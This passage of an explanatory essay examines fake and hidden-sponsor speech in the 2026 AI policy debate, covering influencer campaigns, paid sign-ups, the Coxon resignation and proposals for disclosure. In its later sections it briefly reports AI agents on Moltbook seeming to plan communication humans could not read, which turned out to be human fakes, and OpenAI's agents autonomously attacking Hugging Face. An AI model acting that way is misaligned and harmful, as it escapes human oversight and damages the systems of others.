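Johnston traced the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have gone out of business. It had apparently worked for various clients for years and also supported the Rapid Support Forces, one side in Sudan's civil war. Nvidia told the Midas Project that it had recently become aware of the accounts and had tried and failed to identify their source.

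Nvidia's benefit from the posts isn't evidence that it or somebody close to it paid for them, although that is the obvious suspicion. Similarly, China's possible benefit from fewer American data centers isn't evidence that it pays people who oppose them. Investors and Chinese chip buyers also gain from looser export controls. The operation's contracts or bank records could identify the client, but its posts probably can't.

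### Build American AI's offers to influencers

Hidden sponsors can also use real people. In the spring of 2026, marketing agencies working for Build American AI offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from China's technological rise. They also approached Lorenz, who reports on paid political influencers, and she published the story in WIRED. A staff member at SM4, the agency that ran the campaign, said the aim was to subtly shift the debate by presenting Chinese AI as a danger to Americans' safety and well-being.

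This is some of the strongest evidence about these campaigns because Lorenz received the offer herself and the agency named its client. The offer shows what the campaign was willing to pay, but not how many people accepted or what they earned. The Tech Oversight Project's press release about Lorenz's story, *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), describes the resulting posts as undisclosed advertisements on TikTok and Instagram and says the agencies sought out "left-of-center" influencers.

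The choice of influencers matters because a left-leaning audience might not trust a message from Silicon Valley investors but could be persuaded by the same message from someone they already follow. The influencers may well have agreed with the message. China's progress in AI is a subject of debate, and a paid speaker can be right. But viewers who don't know the speaker was paid can't take that into account.

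A milder complaint concerns Build American AI's executive director, Nathan Leamer. Nonzero's *AI and the New McCarthyism* points out that Leamer often criticizes prominent AI skeptics on X, where his profile calls him a "Suburban Dad" who works "at intersection of tech and public policy". The profile doesn't name his employer. Readers would be better informed if it did, but Leamer's job is public and easy to look up, unlike the influencers' contracts.

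### Urban Legend's links

In January 2026, more than a dozen conservative influencers posted similar criticisms of the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, Johnston (2026) asked whether someone was paying them. The similarity was suspicious, but political allies often copy one another, and a lobbyist can send them all the same talking points without paying them.

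Ten months later, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* presented much better evidence about a larger set of posts. Its author, Philip Dowdell, looked at the links instead of the wording. A company that pays influencers by the click gives each one a special link to count clicks. The link usually takes readers first to a tracking address with a code for the influencer and the campaign, and then almost instantly to the article.

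Dowdell found more than 8,000 posts whose links passed through the same tracking address, mycreator.studio. Most had nothing to do with AI, but the rest included posts from at least two dozen AI campaigns, each promoting a different web page. More than 80 influencers took part in these campaigns, the latest of which ended on November 10, 2026.

Several facts connect the address to Urban Legend, a right-wing influencer marketing company. Many of the links ended in a tag that named "urban_legend" as the source of the visit. An older address that WIRED tied to the company in 2022 sent readers through the same tracker. According to an archived copy of the company's terms from 2023, influencers receive fees for "conversions", such as clicks or sign-ups. One person who had shared more than 100 of the links publicly invited others to become paid influencers through Urban Legend.

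This makes payment very likely but doesn't show how much anyone earned, and an influencer whose followers ignored the link may have received nothing. Model Republic writes that the influencers have "likely" been paid. The headline of Radauskas (2026), *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics*, omits that qualification, although the article's summary says the influencers "allegedly" boosted the sales.

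The clients are harder to identify than the company. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group linked to David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI. Several campaigns helped Nvidia. But the articles don't show who paid for the campaigns, because anyone can pay to promote an article without being its author or subject. Urban Legend declined to comment.

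The campaigns also don't appear to have had a single sponsor. One of the most common themes was that Anthropic and OpenAI were "woke", which would be an odd message for a group whose backers include OpenAI's president. Three of the promoted articles took a cautious or pro-safety position on AI. If someone paid influencers to share those articles without disclosure, that was also hidden sponsorship, and the sponsor is also unknown.

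Some of the articles were probably advertisements themselves. The campaigns promoted five articles from Trending Politics, a conservative news site, which had filed four of them under "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Readers might have noticed the label if they clicked through, but the influencer's post alone would have given them no warning. Every unsigned policy editorial that another site, Lyceum, published in its first two months was part of an Urban Legend campaign.

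### Half a million "grassroots" supporters

Build American AI also claims 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had gathered most of them through advertisements on Google and Meta's platforms. The advertisements asked people to leave their contact details to help America "beat China" in AI or keep jobs at home. They had cost between $500,000 and $600,000 by early March 2026. If they produced all the sign-ups, each supporter cost $1.00 to $1.20, roughly twice what the broadband industry had paid for each of its net neutrality comments.

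These supporters seem to be mostly real, and advertising for members is normal in politics, but the number of sign-ups may not be good evidence of public support. The advertisements had between 10 and 12 million views, or one sign-up for every 20 to 24 views. That rate is high for online advertising, which suggests either that some names came from elsewhere or that signing up took very little effort. Leaders of Leading the Future later put the total at nearly a million.

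Some people may also have misunderstood what they were joining. One advertisement read "Congress must act now", and another asked for support for a national standard. Both could appeal to someone who wants strict rules, but the group's template letter to legislators reads "let's clear away unnecessary regulations". Transformer compares the list with Stand With Crypto, a similar operation by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase that made it harder for politicians and journalists to say that few voters cared about cryptocurrency. Representatives of Build American AI and Leading the Future did not address Transformer's questions about the campaign.

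Brad Carson, a leader of Public First Action, called the list "vaporware". His group, which supports regulation, has presented its own work as a fight against "Big Tech", but its only disclosed donor at the time was Anthropic, then worth $380 billion. The donation was disclosed, so this isn't hidden sponsorship, but a voter who hears only the slogan would probably not guess that an AI company funds the group.

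Election advertisements can also leave voters unaware of which industry is behind them. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA", while another praised Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior". Neither line is about AI. The super PACs didn't invent a speaker, and anyone can find the McAdams advertisement and its sponsor in Google's public database. But voters can't tell from the sponsor's name, Think Big, which industry is behind it.

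### Creators who warn about AI

AI safety groups have also tried to reach people through the creators those people already follow. The Frame Fellowship trains people to make videos and other material about AI risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes a fellowship event in Berkeley where creators who usually covered romance novels, climate change or tech tips got advice on warning their audiences that AI could wipe out humanity.

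The fellowship published its results in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In eight weeks, its members made more than 260 pieces of content, which received an estimated total of more than seven million views, or about 27,000 per piece. Afterwards, 60 percent of the members received funding, contracts or partnerships from organizations that included the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, which both campaign for strict limits on advanced AI. Some supporters of the AI industry call this network of funders and advocates the "Doomer Industrial Complex".

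The method resembles Build American AI's. In both cases, an organization with a position on AI policy gives money or help to creators whose followers came for something else, hoping that someone familiar will be more convincing than a press release. The creators in either group may be sincere. It would be inconsistent to call one group shills and the other educators because of what they say about AI.

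Unlike the influencer campaign for Build American AI, the fellowship has worked in public. It named the later funders itself and let reporters see the training, which Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us* describes first-hand. The Build American AI campaign became public because an agency made an offer to a journalist who then reported it.

Being open with reporters about funding doesn't mean that viewers knew about it. Few people who come across a video on TikTok will have read a forum post about who funds its creator. A video that names ControlAI as its sponsor is an ordinary advertisement, but without that label it would be hidden sponsorship, just as an unlabeled video paid for by Build American AI would be. A Future of Life Institute grant that lets the creator choose the subject and the words is closer to a journalism grant, but viewers would still have reason to want to know about it.

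The fellowship's totals don't show how many of its videos fall into each group. Someone could find out by collecting the 260 pieces, establishing which creators had received money and when, and checking each piece for a label, roughly as Dowdell did. Until then, the public record doesn't show whether all of these creators named their sponsors or some hid them.

### How far OpenAI is responsible

Critics often call Leading the Future "OpenAI's super PAC", but an OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that the company has no corporate affiliation with the super PAC or with Build American AI and has "not provided funding or any other support to them". In June 2026, OpenAI added that it doesn't direct the super PAC's activities and can't see into its operations.

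OpenAI's president and its chief lobbyist have closer ties to the super PAC than that statement suggests. Brockman gave it $25 million, which he and OpenAI describe as a personal donation. WIRED reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, "helped set up" the super PAC. Lehane said he is "not involved" in its daily operations and hasn't given it feedback since it launched. Obsolete also reports that Leamer referred to OpenAI as a funder of Build American AI in a text message to a Transformer journalist. OpenAI denied this as well.

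Leamer ought to know who funds his organization, so the message is the most direct evidence against the company's denial. But he may have been speaking loosely. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist, writes that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" when describing what Leading the Future wants. Build American AI's donor list could settle the question, but the group doesn't have to publish it.

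New York Times reporter Teddy Schleifer has observed that a personal donation is convenient for a company because it can disown the gift or take credit for it as needed. That is a good reason to hold Brockman and Lehane partly responsible for the super PAC's behavior, especially if they could stop conduct they know about, but it isn't evidence that either of them knew about Acutus or John Doomer. Obsolete concludes that OpenAI's leaders deliberately used intermediaries to distance the company from its dirty tricks. The known facts fit that conclusion, but they also fit a rich donor who paid little attention to the contractors.

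Johnston has a personal stake in this dispute. He writes that the same political network had targeted him with an anonymous account that posted AI-generated tweets. A reader of his Acutus article also complained that Model Republic's About page didn't name an author or explain where its money came from. Those are reasonable questions for a publication that investigates hidden funding, though the version of the article on Model Republic's site does carry his name.

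### Which campaigns needed AI

Most of these campaigns could have run in much the same way before language models.

| Campaign | Known or likely use of AI | How it could have worked without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Acutus | Wrote nearly all the articles and probably conducted interviews | With one or two hired writers |
| "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer" | Not established | One person could run both accounts |
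| Nvidia's invented supporters | Not established | With paid staff, as at the Internet Research Agency |
| Build American AI's influencers | None needed | Agencies recruited real people |
| Urban Legend | Probably wrote other editorials at Lyceum | The company tracked and paid real influencers |
| Build American AI's supporters | None needed | Advertisements recruited real people |
| Frame Fellowship | None needed | Trainers worked with real creators |

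Acutus relied on AI the most, but it published only 94 articles in just under four months, or about five and a half a week. One or two people could have written that many. With AI, the site didn't need to hire those writers, who would have known what it was and might have talked about it, as former employees of the Internet Research Agency did.

Model Republic's test rated most of Lyceum's editorials that weren't connected to Urban Legend as largely AI-generated. Cheap articles on other subjects can make a site that publishes paid editorials look like a magazine instead of an advertising page, much as posts about sports seem to have disguised the Yard Signs network.

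Most of the money went to things that AI can't supply. Build American AI's agencies offered influencers $5,000 for a single video when a video of an AI-generated person probably cost between $1 and $3 to make. At those prices, $5,000 would have paid for at least 1,600 videos of avatars praising American AI. The agencies apparently thought that one real person with followers was a better purchase.

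## What does suspicion of fake speech do to the debate about AI danger?

Knowing that a crowd might be fake makes its agreement much weaker evidence, even when the crowd is real. It also gives people an easy reason to dismiss their opponents. In the debate about AI danger, critics have used that reason against a researcher who spoke under his own name and whose colleagues publicly agreed with him. But suspicion has sometimes been justified, as in early 2026, when people turned out to be behind posts that many readers had taken for AI systems plotting in private.

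### How a small chance of fakery devalues agreement

Take the earlier example of ten independent people who are each right 60 percent of the time. If all ten endorse a claim, the odds in its favor are about 58 to 1. Now add a 1 percent chance that one operator wrote all ten endorsements and would have done so whether or not the claim was true. The ratio becomes

(0.99 × 0.6¹⁰ + 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.01) ≈ 0.0160 / 0.0101 ≈ 1.6

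Someone who started out undecided should now be 61 percent sure of the claim instead of 98 percent. Together, the ten endorsements are only slightly stronger evidence than one endorsement from a person known to be real, which would favor the claim by 1.5 to 1.

The drop is this large because ten independent people would all endorse even a true claim only about 0.6 percent of the time, while the operator produces ten endorsements every time. Seeing ten endorsements therefore raises the probability that an operator is behind them from 1 percent to about 77 percent.

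| Chance that one operator wrote all ten | Odds in favor of the claim | How sure an undecided reader should be |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 to 1 | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30 to 1 | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.4 to 1 | 86% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.6 to 1 | 61% |
| 1 in 10 | 1.05 to 1 | 51% |

More endorsements don't help. If there is a 1 percent chance that an operator wrote them, twenty unanimous endorsements favor the claim by only 1.004 to 1, because twenty real people all agree even more rarely than ten do. A crowd that splits seven to three favors the claim by about 5 to 1, but this assumes that an operator would never write the three dissents, and a careful one would write a few.

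Real people also share news sources and friends, so they agree more often than this model allows. Their agreement was therefore never evidence as strong as 58 to 1, and it is also a weaker sign that the speech is fake. In practice, the figure would start lower and fall less, but it would still fall.

### Evidence that keeps its value

An operator can't easily invent a person with a known employer, former colleagues and years of published work. If such a person has been right on 90 percent of similar questions, their endorsement favors a claim by 9 to 1. That is more than ten anonymous accounts provide once there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they are fake. Named people's opinions can still depend on one another. Three members of one team who have read the same internal documents count for less than three strangers, and if two of them are only repeating the third, all three count as one.

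Suspicion of fake speech does not weaken an argument that readers can check. Readers who distrust Johnston's watchdog group, for example, could still look at the Acutus news site's code themselves.

Most people can't check a technical argument about whether a future AI system would escape human control. They have to rely on what other people say about it, so suspicion about who is speaking does more damage in this debate than in a debate about something like data center noise.

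### Whom people call bots

People tend to be quicker to suspect fake speech from those they disagree with. In *Disagree? You Must be a Bot!*, Wischnewski, Bernemann and colleagues (2021) showed 151 people 24 Twitter profiles that looked human, automated or ambiguous, and asked whether each belonged to a human or a bot. Participants who knew Twitter well rated the profiles they disagreed with as more bot-like and less credible than those they agreed with. This happened with the clear profiles as well as the ambiguous ones, where the researchers had expected it. The result needs repeating because the sample was small, the bias appeared only among the more experienced users, and bots now write much better.

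Even a slight bias of this kind could have a large effect. An undecided reader might see ten accounts endorse a claim and ten reject it, and think there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the side they like is fake and a 1 in 100 chance that the other side is. By the figures in the table, the ten accounts on the side they like shift the odds by a factor of 30 in its favor, while the other ten shift them back by a factor of only 1.6. The reader ends up 95 percent sure that the side they like is right, although the accounts were evenly divided. A reader with the opposite sympathies ends up 95 percent sure of the opposite.

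People who know a lot about AI can still misjudge whether posts are fake. In September 2025, Sam Altman was reading a Reddit forum for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Many people there said they had switched to Codex, OpenAI's competitor to it. In *Sam Altman expresses concerns about bots distorting online discourse*, Çıtak (2025) quotes Altman as saying he assumed the posts were "all fake/bots", even though he knew that Codex really was growing fast.

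Altman suggested that real people have picked up the habits of language models, that heavy internet users drift toward the same opinions and tone, and that enthusiasm online swings between extremes. He also said competitors might be paying for fake posts. Most of these explanations would make genuine posts look fake. Altman could check his impression against OpenAI's own figures, but an ordinary reader with the same impression would have had no way to correct it.

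Altman concluded that "AI Twitter/AI Reddit feels very fake" in a way it hadn't a year or two earlier. He may well be right about the trend, but his example shows that the feeling is a poor test of any one post. He also co-founded a company that offers people a way to prove online that they are human, so he would benefit if others shared his worry.

### Dismissing real evidence

The liar's dividend is the benefit someone gains by dismissing real evidence as fake, which is possible because people know that fakes exist. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, measured it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real political scandals and then saw hypothetical responses from the politicians involved. Some responses falsely called the story misinformation, and either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or blamed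 political opponents.

Both kinds of false denial raised support for the politician, among opponents as well as supporters, and worked better than apologizing or staying silent. They didn't reduce general trust in the media, and they mostly failed when participants had seen the scandal on video. The video result may not last, because the experiments predate the AI-generated people who now draw large audiences on TikTok. In any case, most evidence about dangerous AI behavior reaches the public as text, such as company incident reports and transcripts of what a model wrote, and politicians in the experiments could successfully deny scandals reported in text.

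Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, shows how fakes could make real evidence of AI danger easier to deny. Only AI agents were supposed to post there, while people watched. Screenshots soon spread in which agents seemed to discuss communicating in ways humans couldn't read. Harlan Stewart looked into three of the most popular screenshots and found that two were connected to people marketing messaging apps for AI agents, and the third showed a post that didn't exist. The security company Wiz then found Moltbook's database exposed. About 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of roughly 88 each, and the site couldn't check whether an agent or a person had written a post.

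In this case, humans posed as AI rather than the reverse. Stewart, who exposed the screenshots, works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone. His findings are more credible because the screenshots seemed to help his own cause. Exposing them also served the institute's long-term interest, since a movement that spreads fake evidence of AI plotting will find it harder to get people to consider real evidence.

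Real evidence appeared later in the year. Obsolete describes revelations that OpenAI's agents had autonomously attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. This story deserves much more belief than the Moltbook posts, because anybody could write a Moltbook post, while OpenAI had access to its agents' records and no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing failure. But the two stories sound alike, so someone who remembered Moltbook might have assumed that people were behind this attack too.

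### The cost of raising the alarm

Warnings about fake speech can also do harm. In *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse* (2024), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch tested this with a survey experiment in the United States. People who read a general warning about disinformation saw it as a greater danger, were less satisfied with how democracy works, and were more willing to support restrictions on online speech.

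The experiment measured attitudes soon after people read one text, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts or what years of such warnings do. The result also doesn't mean that researchers should keep quiet about real operations. But even a true warning does some harm, which is harder to justify when the operation had no audience. The announcement about Chinese accounts and data centers had millions of views, while the posts it exposed had almost none.

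### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, has repeatedly called concern about AI manufactured. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that a company gets rules written to suit itself, usually at its competitors' expense. A month later Sacks extended the accusation to a network of donors and nonprofits, which he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex" and blamed for Americans' distrust of AI.

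In *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Roytburg (2025) explains where the accusation came from. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies tech culture, had mapped hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of AI or a halt to its development. She traced much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that seeks to work out how charity can do the most good. The donors include Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Skype's Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, who is in prison for fraud. By her count, they have put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe.

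Sacks is right that a few rich people pay for much of this work. The Philadelphia Inquirer also reports that donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions to take the risk seriously, and that some groups now pay creators to reach everyone else. Weiss-Blatt concludes that the movement is top-down, not grassroots, which fairly describes many of the organizations. However, her $1 billion includes money for studying the problem, and a grant for technical research isn't a payment for propaganda. Similar views and overlapping donors also don't show that anyone tells the groups what to say.

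The weakest part of the charge is the claim that the money created the public's distrust. Sacks cited a poll in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 gives the same two figures, along with 40 percent for Canada and 36 percent for the Netherlands, and American publicity is unlikely to explain why the Dutch are pessimistic too.

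The public also worries about different things from the donors. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people fear cheating, bias and job losses. The Seismic Foundation, which does marketing for AI safety, found in its own research that the public ranks extinction last among its concerns about AI, though the foundation would presumably have preferred a different result. If $1 billion of propaganda had shaped American opinion, extinction should rank first.

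Sacks comes from the venture capital industry and later launched an AI super PAC. These interests don't make his claims false, but they are a reason to check them against polls and grant records.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had previously worked at OpenAI for almost three years. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Within days, the post had more than 100 million views.

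Several people called it a stunt anyway. Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, describes the most detailed case, by a researcher named Parker Thayer. Thayer saw "the start of a VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI. He gave three grounds:

- In the first minutes, accounts belonging to people who fear extinction from AI had shared the post.
- Those people belonged to the same funding networks as the AI companies. Moskovitz and Tallinn, who fund AI safety groups, are also investors in Anthropic.
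- The post appeared close to the release of a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, who proposed banning superintelligence.

Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, replied that the groundwork for "this psy op (for lack of a better term)" had been laid long before. Stauffer (2026) raised the question of timing in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection. A week after the post, Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

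Thayer's observations would support his theory only if they were more likely with a hidden campaign than without one. His first observation is about equally likely either way, because people who already worry about extinction would share a warning about it before others did. The timing is also weak evidence. AI was in the news so often in 2026 that almost any resignation would have happened around the time of some bill or announcement, and a senator can choose to publish a bill when the subject is popular.

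The shared funding is real, but it doesn't fit the theory well. Coxon attacked Anthropic by name while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Moskovitz and Tallinn might gain from rules that only large companies can afford to follow, as the usual argument about regulatory capture holds, but they would not obviously gain from a ban on the technology Anthropic is trying to build.

Some coordination did take place. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes in his newsletter, Interconnects, that Coxon arranged an exclusive story with The Wall Street Journal before he posted. On the same day, Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee who warns about AI, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast. Lambert also suspects that Coxon asked advocacy groups in advance to share the post, though he offers no evidence for this. He calls this "opportunistic media coordination" and not a mass political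 campaign, partly because nobody involved seems to have expected such a large audience. Lambert had no reason to defend Coxon's message, since he thinks extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing.

The word "orchestrated" can refer to both planning publicity and faking opinion. Coxon used his own name, and nobody has produced evidence that anyone paid him. If Lambert's suspicion about group chats is right, there was some hidden coordination among the first people to share the post, but they were real people who agreed with it.

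Coxon told Axios, for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares. He therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns equity in OpenAI, but his post criticized that company too. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong.

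### What the reaction to Coxon proved

The size of Coxon's audience is weak evidence of whether he was right. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with the audiences for earlier resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 made a similar complaint and had 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about one million in its first 48 hours. Coxon's audience in September was about 100 times Sharma's, but the case for worrying about AI had not grown stronger in proportion.

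Lichtenberg attributes the difference mainly to timing, since the public had turned against data centers in the meantime. He also suggests an "availability cascade", an idea from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which people find a belief more plausible because they keep hearing it, and make it seem more plausible to others by repeating it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so neither the views nor the cascade shows whether Coxon was right.

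Obsolete responded to the suspicions by joking that if an astroturfing campaign could get 100 million views in a day, "the AI industry would have a much better image." The argument is reasonable, because known networks of accounts posting AI-written text have struggled to get even a few dozen views per post. Fake accounts are therefore an unlikely explanation for Coxon's audience. But the launch could still have been planned, since many successful films have both a planned launch and a real audience. The view count also isn't a count of people, since one person can see a post several times.

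The responses from Coxon's colleagues were better evidence than the view count. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, who also work on safety at Anthropic, supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate".

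These statements nearly settle Coxon's claim about what people who build AI believe. Hubinger is one of those people and says he believes it. How many others agree is less certain. Lambert thinks a substantial group of employees at the leading companies do, though perhaps not a majority.

Whether AI really could kill everyone is a different question. On that question, the endorsements from Hubinger, Marks and Benton are weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be, because the three share an employer, much of their information and probably many friends. This is true whether or not their work distorts their judgment. Lambert writes that people at these companies, especially Anthropic, work with "a religious energy" that distorts how they see the technology. Someone else might say that they see it more clearly because they work with the strongest models.

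Coxon's testimony is also limited because his main warning was a forecast. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would do later. Headlines called him a whistleblower, but readers have to judge his warning by the reasons for it.

### When funding is a reason for doubt

It is sensible to give less weight to paid testimony. If a spokesperson would make the same statement whether or not it was true, hearing it should not change how likely a listener thinks it is. But it is a mistake to treat the payment as evidence against the claim, because people also pay to spread true claims. Philosophers call this the genetic fallacy, judging a claim by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it.

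Adelstein responded to Sacks's accusation by saying that some wealthy people's agreement that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it." Sponsorship isn't an argument against Build American AI's warnings about China either.

Sometimes funding is a reason to do more than give a claim less weight. A donor might pay for ten studies and publish only the three it likes. A donor can also affect which questions people ask. Kokotajlo told the Inquirer that the safety movement risks being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them. His concern is that money could make warnings milder, the reverse of what Sacks alleged. Addressing either problem requires looking for the unpublished studies and the questions nobody asked, which takes more work than looking up the donor.

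It also matters whether the worry or the funding came first. Tallinn and Moskovitz may have chosen to fund people who were already worried about AI. In that case, the grants explain why those people have offices and staff, but not why they hold their views.

A memo that circulated in the White House two weeks after Coxon's post strayed far from the claim it was supposed to answer. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy for *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. In the memo, a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work for the White House wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "shrimp over families", a reference to the movement's interest in animal welfare. The adviser named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, among the people who built the movement's network.

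Anthropic's leaders have tried to distance themselves from effective altruism. Amodei denies being a member, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, has said "I don't identify with that terminology." Their denials leave out that Daniela's husband used to run a philanthropy devoted to AI safety and that two of the movement's best-known donors were early investors in the company. But even if Amodei were a devoted effective altruist, that would have no bearing on whether an AI system can escape human control.

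Dislike of the movement extends beyond Trump's allies. A Democratic donor who has invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's claims about AI safety were "bullshit". But a person can distrust a campaign and still agree with its conclusion. Musk, who had called the reaction to Coxon a psy op, also called for slowing down AI development.

Another problem with the theory that warnings are really marketing is that almost no evidence could count against it. A company that says its product is safe is advertising, and under this theory so is a company that says its product might kill everyone, because the warning makes the product sound powerful. Since the theory fits both statements, it is no use for judging which is true. It would be more useful to look for actions that require a sacrifice, such as a company supporting rules that would delay its own products, or employees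 giving up shares to say what they think.

### Who loses most

Suspicion hurts unknown people more than famous ones. Kevin Leyton-Brown, who co-wrote the *Science* article on swarms, expects people to trust unknown voices on social media less. He told UBC Computer Science that this could give celebrities more power and make it harder for grassroots messages to be heard, even though it might sound like a good thing.

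After Coxon's post, critics searched his account's metadata and personal details for signs that something was wrong, according to Interconnects. Unlike most people, he could point to two well-known employers, a national newspaper and colleagues who vouched for him. A resident who complains about a data center from a new account with 12 followers has none of these. An AI company employee who wants to report a problem without losing their job is in an even worse position, because staying anonymous removes the evidence that they are a real person.

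Readers may also mistake people who write in a second language for bots because of unusual phrasing. Litman found that many apparent survey bots were people abroad who were cheating, but honest people with the same level of English would look just as suspicious.

Organizations without a following can pay creators whom audiences already know to carry their message. The Inquirer reports that ControlAI's YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views for all of its videos in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with an established creator got 1.6 million. A neighborhood group with no budget can't do this. If audiences stop listening to strangers, funded campaigns will adjust more easily than the spontaneous ones that astroturfing imitates.

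Small groups also have to spend time checking whether the people who contact them are real. "Michael Chen", the apparently invented reporter from Acutus, targeted PauseAI too, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. A group that ignores unknown reporters after such an experience will miss some real ones, and freelance journalists will find it harder to get interviews.

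### Warnings about swarms are claims about AI danger too

The claim that AI systems could fake a majority is itself a claim about AI risk and should be treated the same way as a claim about extinction. Some of those who make it, such as Alethea and the AI companies, have the commercial interests described earlier.

PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* uses the Acutus case to argue for a pause. It also calls OpenAI the likely backer of Acutus, which goes further than the investigation it relies on. Johnston traced the site through contractors to a super PAC that OpenAI's president funds. PauseAI predicts that the next AI models will be even better at influencing the public undetected. This might be true, but a news site with almost no readers is weak evidence for it.

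The academics who wrote the *Science* article have less to gain because most of them don't sell a defense against swarms, although a frightening article brings researchers attention and grants. Researchers who think the threat is exaggerated get attention too, and being wrong could hurt their reputations.

These interests are a reason to ask which parts of the warning other people can test. Anyone with a suitable computer can repeat Olejnik's experiment, whatever they think of his motives, to test the claim that cheap models can write personas without any company's permission. The claim that swarms could gradually change a community's norms is still a forecast.

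## What would make real opinion easier to recognize?

No single measure would expose false identity, hidden sponsorship and hidden coordination. Letting researchers study removed accounts, or people prove they are real, would help against fake accounts. Only disclosure rules would help much against real people who hide who pays them. Randomly selected panels avoid most of the problem because nobody can volunteer for them, but they consult only a few people at a time.

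The table shows how each proposal would handle two cases. One is a foreign persona network with no audience, like the accounts that complained about data centers. The other is a real influencer who takes $5,000 for a video and doesn't say who paid.

| Proposal | Deception it addresses | Foreign network with no audience | Influencer with a hidden sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving researchers the removed accounts | False identity, hidden coordination | Shows that nobody responded | No help, because platforms rarely remove real people's accounts |
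| AI Influence Observatory | False identity, hidden coordination | Could publish a rating of the network | Could record a case that somebody else uncovers |
| Personhood credentials | False identity | Make the network smaller and more expensive | No help |
| Labels for AI content | False identity | Help if the operator complies or hidden marks survive | No help with naming the sponsor |
| Sponsor disclosure | Hidden sponsorship | Little help, because the operator would ignore it | Tells viewers who paid |
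| Random citizen panels | None directly | Keep the personas out | Let members hear the other side |

### Giving researchers the removed accounts

Until 2022, Twitter and other platforms often let outsiders check their findings about influence operations. According to DiResta, a platform's staff found the accounts involved through signals only they could see, such as IP addresses, login patterns and devices. After removing the accounts, the platform gave their posts to independent researchers and sometimes to the public. The researchers worked out whom the accounts had impersonated, how they had coordinated and whether anyone had paid attention. They also looked for the same operators on other platforms, and their findings sometimes contradicted the original platform's conclusion about who was responsible.

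Outside researchers could analyze such data quickly. Twitter released its data on the 2022 midterm networks on October 26, and six days later the Stanford Internet Observatory and its partner published an analysis showing that most of the tweets got no likes. X's August 2026 announcement about Chinese accounts left open how many likes their posts got.

Elon Musk bought Twitter the day after that release. At first he seemed to support the practice and reposted a message promoting the Stanford analysis. But within months, congressional investigators and writers working from Twitter's internal files were describing contacts between platforms, researchers and government agencies as a censorship scheme. By early 2024, X had largely withdrawn from companies' arrangements for sharing information about influence networks. The Stanford researchers found that 81 China-linked accounts were still active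 on X after Meta had identified them.

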